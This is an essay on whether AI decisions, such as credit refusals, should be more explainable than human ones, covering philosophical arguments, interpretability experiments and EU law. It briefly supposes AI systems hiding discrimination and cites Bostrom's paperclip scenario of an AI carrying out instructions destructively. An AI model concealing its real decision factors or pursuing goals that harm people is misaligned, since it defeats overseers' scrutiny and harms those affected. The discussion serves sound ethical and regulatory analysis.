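Researchers examined a model that looks for security flaws in computer code. They could tell from its internal activity whether its reasoning had identified a flaw. But a program given only the text did about as well, so the activity might have reflected only the words the model was rereading. The researchers then suppressed the part of the activity associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random parts. This is modest evidence that the activity helped cause the verdicts, and no lender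 could run a similar experiment on its loan officers.

Access to a model's internals doesn't by itself give an officer a readable explanation. Sarkar notes that anyone with the model can in theory reproduce a decision and inspect every number behind it, but the numbers still need summarising. In a second study, Li and colleagues tried seven kinds of analysis to find a compact mechanism behind a model's response to hints from an authority, but none of the analyses isolated one.

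## Whether AI should have to explain more than people do

The baker can't count on either a loan officer or an AI model to report what really caused a refusal. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand a fuller explanation from the model. Hill sets out their double standard argument like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
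3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

Experiments like the ones with stockings and swapped photographs support the first premise. The second premise is based on the idea that we let people make important decisions they can't fully explain, so the same amount of transparency should be good enough for AI.

### What Zerilli and colleagues defend

Hill takes the argument from Zerilli and colleagues but goes further than they do. They support a legal right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and want algorithms to be more transparent, but they object to the demand that people be able to inspect a system's internal workings. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should use an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that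 judges and doctors have never had to meet such a standard. Imposing it on AI could prevent better decisions in the fields that need them most.

Zerilli and colleagues rely on a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says we can explain behaviour by citing physics and chemistry, how the parts of a system work together, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her friends need no further explanation. A list of her brain states would only confuse them. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions to resemble the one about Mary's savings. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that she would have got the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

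They also think the required transparency should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. But if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think stricter rules for AI would probably be justified. They saw no such case for stricter rules on transparency, because as far as they knew, nobody had argued that AI could become more transparent than people.

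That case is easier to make now, because a lender can change one entry in the baker's file and run the model again. A loan officer who remembers the original file can't judge the changed one afresh. If regulators should require more of AI where it can do better, Zerilli and colleagues have a reason to require more of it here.

### Reasons that people live up to

The philosopher Uwe Peters rejects the first premise, arguing that people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves to acting on that reason in future. The officer in the earlier example refused the baker because of a resemblance to a past defaulter, but cited a trading history of less than three years. If the officer approves a florist a month later who has traded for two years, colleagues may complain about the inconsistency, so the officer has a motive to apply the three-year rule from now on. The stated reason will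 therefore help to cause later refusals even though it didn't cause the first.

A separate program that explains a credit model has no such effect on the model. If the program reports that the model relies on age when the model relies on ethnicity, the report will still be wrong next year unless a developer notices.

Peters cites follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs. People who had explained their "choice" of a face they had rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a similar study, researchers misled people about their own views on a policy. Many accepted the view attributed to them and still held it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

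This makes people more predictable, but the baker still doesn't learn what caused the first refusal. It may even do harm, since an invented reason has become a rule that will keep other young businesses from getting loans.

Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But inconsistency is easy to miss when each applicant sees only one decision. The noise audits show that an organisation can overlook a great deal of inconsistency, although they compared different people rather than one person's decisions over time.

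Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions, and the evidence supports this. But the difference may not last. A lender could save a language model's stated reasons, give them to the model with the next application, and test whether its decisions are consistent with them.

### Courts, colleagues and appeals

Jocelyn Maclure objects that the first premise compares AI with an isolated human mind. Judges and officials work within institutions that require them to give reasons, let others challenge those reasons and sometimes overturn the result. An officer may not fully understand why they refused an application, but a supervisor can read the written justification and the baker can complain. Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

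This duty comes from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who exercise power over others to justify it on grounds that people with different outlooks could accept. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) makes the related point that the social setting in which doctors work helps to explain their decisions, even when the doctors themselves can't. Adams thinks AI decisions have no comparable background.

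Zerilli and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and judges seem about as vulnerable to prejudicial publicity as jurors. Groups don't always examine reasons carefully either. In one experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

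According to *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), appeal judges in American federal courts typically take the trial court's findings of fact as given and ask whether the trial judge made a legal error. If they suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor simply favours the police, they still review the reasons in the written opinion. An appeal can therefore establish whether a decision was justified without revealing what caused it.

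The institutions Maclure describes let people challenge decisions even though human minds remain opaque. They can do the same for decisions made with AI, and Maclure accepts that institutional remedies for opacity are often more trustworthy than technical ones. The fair comparison is between an officer with a supervisor and a complaints procedure, and a model with whatever safeguards the lender provides. If the lender replaces its officers with a model and closes the complaints desk, the baker loses a way to challenge the decision, even if the model is no more opaque than the officers were.

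### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Hill disputes only the second premise. Human thought processes are hidden, but they are much the same from person to person and have changed slowly, so we know roughly what to expect. A lender knows that a loan officer may favour applicants with a firm handshake and can train its staff to avoid this. But AI systems learn from very different data, have different goals and change quickly. A credit model might give applicants lower scores for something no officer would consider, such as what time they filled in the form.

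Hill worries that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill also takes from Nick Bostrom the more extreme worry that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. A human official would not do that, even one whose motives were unclear.

Human decisions vary more than this suggests, as the differences between judges' sentences show. A fixed credit model is also more stable than a loan officer in that it gives the same estimate for the same file every time, and the lender can test it on a hundred thousand files before using it. It also can't do much except produce a number. Hill's argument is more worrying for an AI system that can act on its own in many settings, where no test could cover everything it might do.

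The argument also supports only some kinds of transparency. If the danger lies in a hidden process, plausible reasons from the system won't remove it and, as Hill points out, could disguise it. Developers and regulators would need to test the system's behaviour and examine its internal workings. This is a good reason to ask more of AI than of people, but it does little to determine what the lender should write to the baker.

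### When stated reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for AI in two situations. One is when a design fault causes harm. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after an automatic system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, which had malfunctioned. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high wouldn't help anyone prevent the next crash.

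Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can choose and change an algorithm's design, whereas nobody can redesign an officer's brain. This makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does. If developers can show how it works at a reasonable cost, they should do so by default.

Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this. Crash investigators need to know how the system was designed, but a driver who asks why her insurance is expensive usually doesn't. Investigators also look beyond stated reasons when people fail. After a run of bad loans, a lender might examine its officers' training, workload and bonuses. A demand for technical records that experts can inspect is therefore compatible with giving the baker a short, plain explanation.

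The other situation involves a system whose workings nobody can translate into reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures and depends on a combination of pixel values such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

Nobody can say what "belief" about dogs this represents. Another program might offer a readable approximation, but we couldn't be sure it matched how the network really works. They conclude that we have to fall back on describing the design.

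But a description of the design may be no more useful. A baker who received a formula like this would understand no more than before, and neither would most experts. The lender would have to choose between rejecting the model and relying on tests. It could also test whether the approximation correctly predicts how the model responds to thousands of altered files. If it does, it deserves some confidence, though it might still fail on an unusual file.

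### Tested but unexplained tools

The philosopher Alex John London would often rely on tests of an AI system's accuracy rather than on explanations of how it works. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium without knowing exactly how they work, because there was good evidence that they worked. In London's view, it would be wrong to give patients a less accurate diagnosis for the sake of an explanation. Suppose that 100 patients have a certain cancer. If an opaque model finds 92 of them and a simpler, explainable model finds 85, choosing the simpler one leaves seven more people undiagnosed.

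A hospital should first find out whether it has to choose between accuracy and explainability. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two.

Michael Da Silva uses a similar argument to answer Maclure. When regulators approve a drug, they can justify their decision with trial results and a comparison of risks and benefits, even if nobody understands the chemistry. Da Silva thinks public reason requires no more than this, at least for the less risky kinds of medical AI. In return, Da Silva wants strict testing before a tool's release and regular independent audits afterwards. If an audit found a strange explanation for a tool's good results, researchers should investigate, but the tool might not have to come off the market.

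Buijsman objects that an accurate tool doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants with help from an AI. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and they put in less effort. A hospital should therefore test how well doctors decide with the tool, as well as how accurate the tool is alone. It doesn't follow that the tool must come with explanations, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations available today have mostly failed to improve decisions.

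A more serious problem with relying on tests is that a dangerous model can pass them. Adams discusses a hypothetical tool, based on a real model, that predicts which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that a hospital can treat the others as outpatients. The model has learned from past records that asthma lowers the risk of death. The records were accurate, but patients with asthma had survived because hospitals gave them intensive care. A test on similar records would confirm the model's predictions, but a hospital that followed them would send home some of the people who most needed treatment.

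A doctor who saw that the model counted asthma as a good sign would spot the mistake immediately. A trial in which hospitals followed the model's advice might reveal it too, but only after patients had suffered.

Lending has a similar weakness because a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a drug trial records what happens to patients with and without the drug. The lender's model could do well in every test while wrongly refusing hundreds of bakers. A lender can also profit from a rule that treats some good borrowers badly, while patients and doctors both want the right diagnosis. London's case for unexplained tools is therefore weaker for loans than for medicine, unless the lender approves some applicants at random to find out what the model gets wrong.

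*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no movement towards one over the six years it covered.

### What the explanation is for

People in these debates often want explanations for different purposes. The table lists four of these purposes and what each would require if the baker applied for a loan. In the last row, the lender is a government agency.

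| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the user | The officer | A reason to trust or doubt this particular 14% |
| Contesting a decision | The baker | The facts and reasoning behind the refusal |
| Finding faults | The lender and its auditors | What actually drives the model's estimates across many files |
| Legitimising public power | Citizens | A public defence of the rules and of the decision to use the model |

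Human irrationality matters most when an explanation is meant to guide the user. As the experiments on explanations found, a loan officer who reads the reasons for a score may become more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. If officers can't use explanations to tell good scores from bad ones, the lender has little reason to provide them as guidance.

Buijsman suggests giving AI a different role instead. One medical system proposes tests for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it by citing the test results. At one health insurer, an AI system pays straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. A lender could do the same by letting its model approve the safest applicants and having officers decide on the others without seeing a score. Anyone refused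 a loan could then ask the officer for the reasons.

This would protect officers from being swayed by a particular number, though they would know that the model had declined to approve any file they received. But it wouldn't make their explanations more faithful. Buijsman answers that colleagues can still judge whether an officer's reasons are good, even if the officer has imperfect self-knowledge.

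Someone who wants to contest a decision may need only good reasons for it. Babic and colleagues distinguish between *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, and *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. They are sceptical of programs that explain refused loans by building a separate, simple formula for each applicant. Such a program might tell Steve that a higher income would have got him the loan, but it would build a different formula for Stacey, and the model used neither. They argue that we can trust a reliable model if its use is ethically justified, even if nobody can explain how it works.

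Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision better than transparency does. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* makes a similar argument about legal decisions, that an AI system's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can justify a decision as well as a person can.

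On this view, the lender owes the baker a good reason for the refusal, whether an officer or a model made the decision. Psychological evidence that people are poor judges of their own motives doesn't weaken the baker's claim to that reason.

But a good reason can still mislead someone who wants to know what to do next. The rationale in the earlier example cited the bakery's short trading history, when the late payments were the decisive factor. A baker who believed it might wait two years and apply again, when proof of the roadworks could have helped straight away. Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opaque decisions undermine people's autonomy in this way, by making it harder for them to shape their lives according to their own goals.

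For this purpose, the baker needs to know which factor really made the difference. An officer may be unable to say, but the lender can find out by changing details in the file and running the model again. The officer's limitations are no reason for the lender to withhold that information.

Finding a model's faults also requires knowing the real causes of its decisions. If a model wrongly recommends sending a patient with asthma home, a doctor could write a sensible justification for it, but that would only make the mistake harder to notice. Human error makes this scrutiny more important, since fallible people choose the training data. But explaining a single decision often isn't enough. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, notes that telling someone why an algorithm denied them benefits may reveal nothing about biased data or the influence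 of the company that supplied the system. Auditors can look for unequal results across thousands of cases, sometimes without understanding the model.

Public authorities also have to justify the decisions they make with AI, because citizens can't switch to another provider. Babic and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that decides who receives donated organs. Patients could understand its calculations perfectly and still object to how it distributes the organs, so the authorities have to defend that distribution on moral grounds. Officials are biased and don't know their own motives, but that is one of the reasons for making them answer to the public, so it doesn't excuse them from giving this defense.

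### What European law requires

The GDPR requires more explanation for automated decisions than for human ones. Under Article 15, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision falls under Article 22, the rule on fully automated decisions. The regulation gives them no matching right to learn how a person weighed the evidence when deciding without an automated system.

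Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not be able to pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data.

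Sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This comes close to the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, since customers don't have to inspect the algorithm. But the court also asks that the justification describe what the lender actually did. A letter that gave the bakery's short trading history as the reason would not do that if the late payments had decided the outcome.

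Smith points out that the limits of Article 22 make the right less useful, and doubts that the recent case law will close the gap between the written protection and its enforcement. A lender may argue that its officer makes the real decision, but after the SCHUFA ruling this defence is weak if the officer almost always follows the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including checks on an individual's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In a credit case, the lender must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

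Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027. Someone refused a loan probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.
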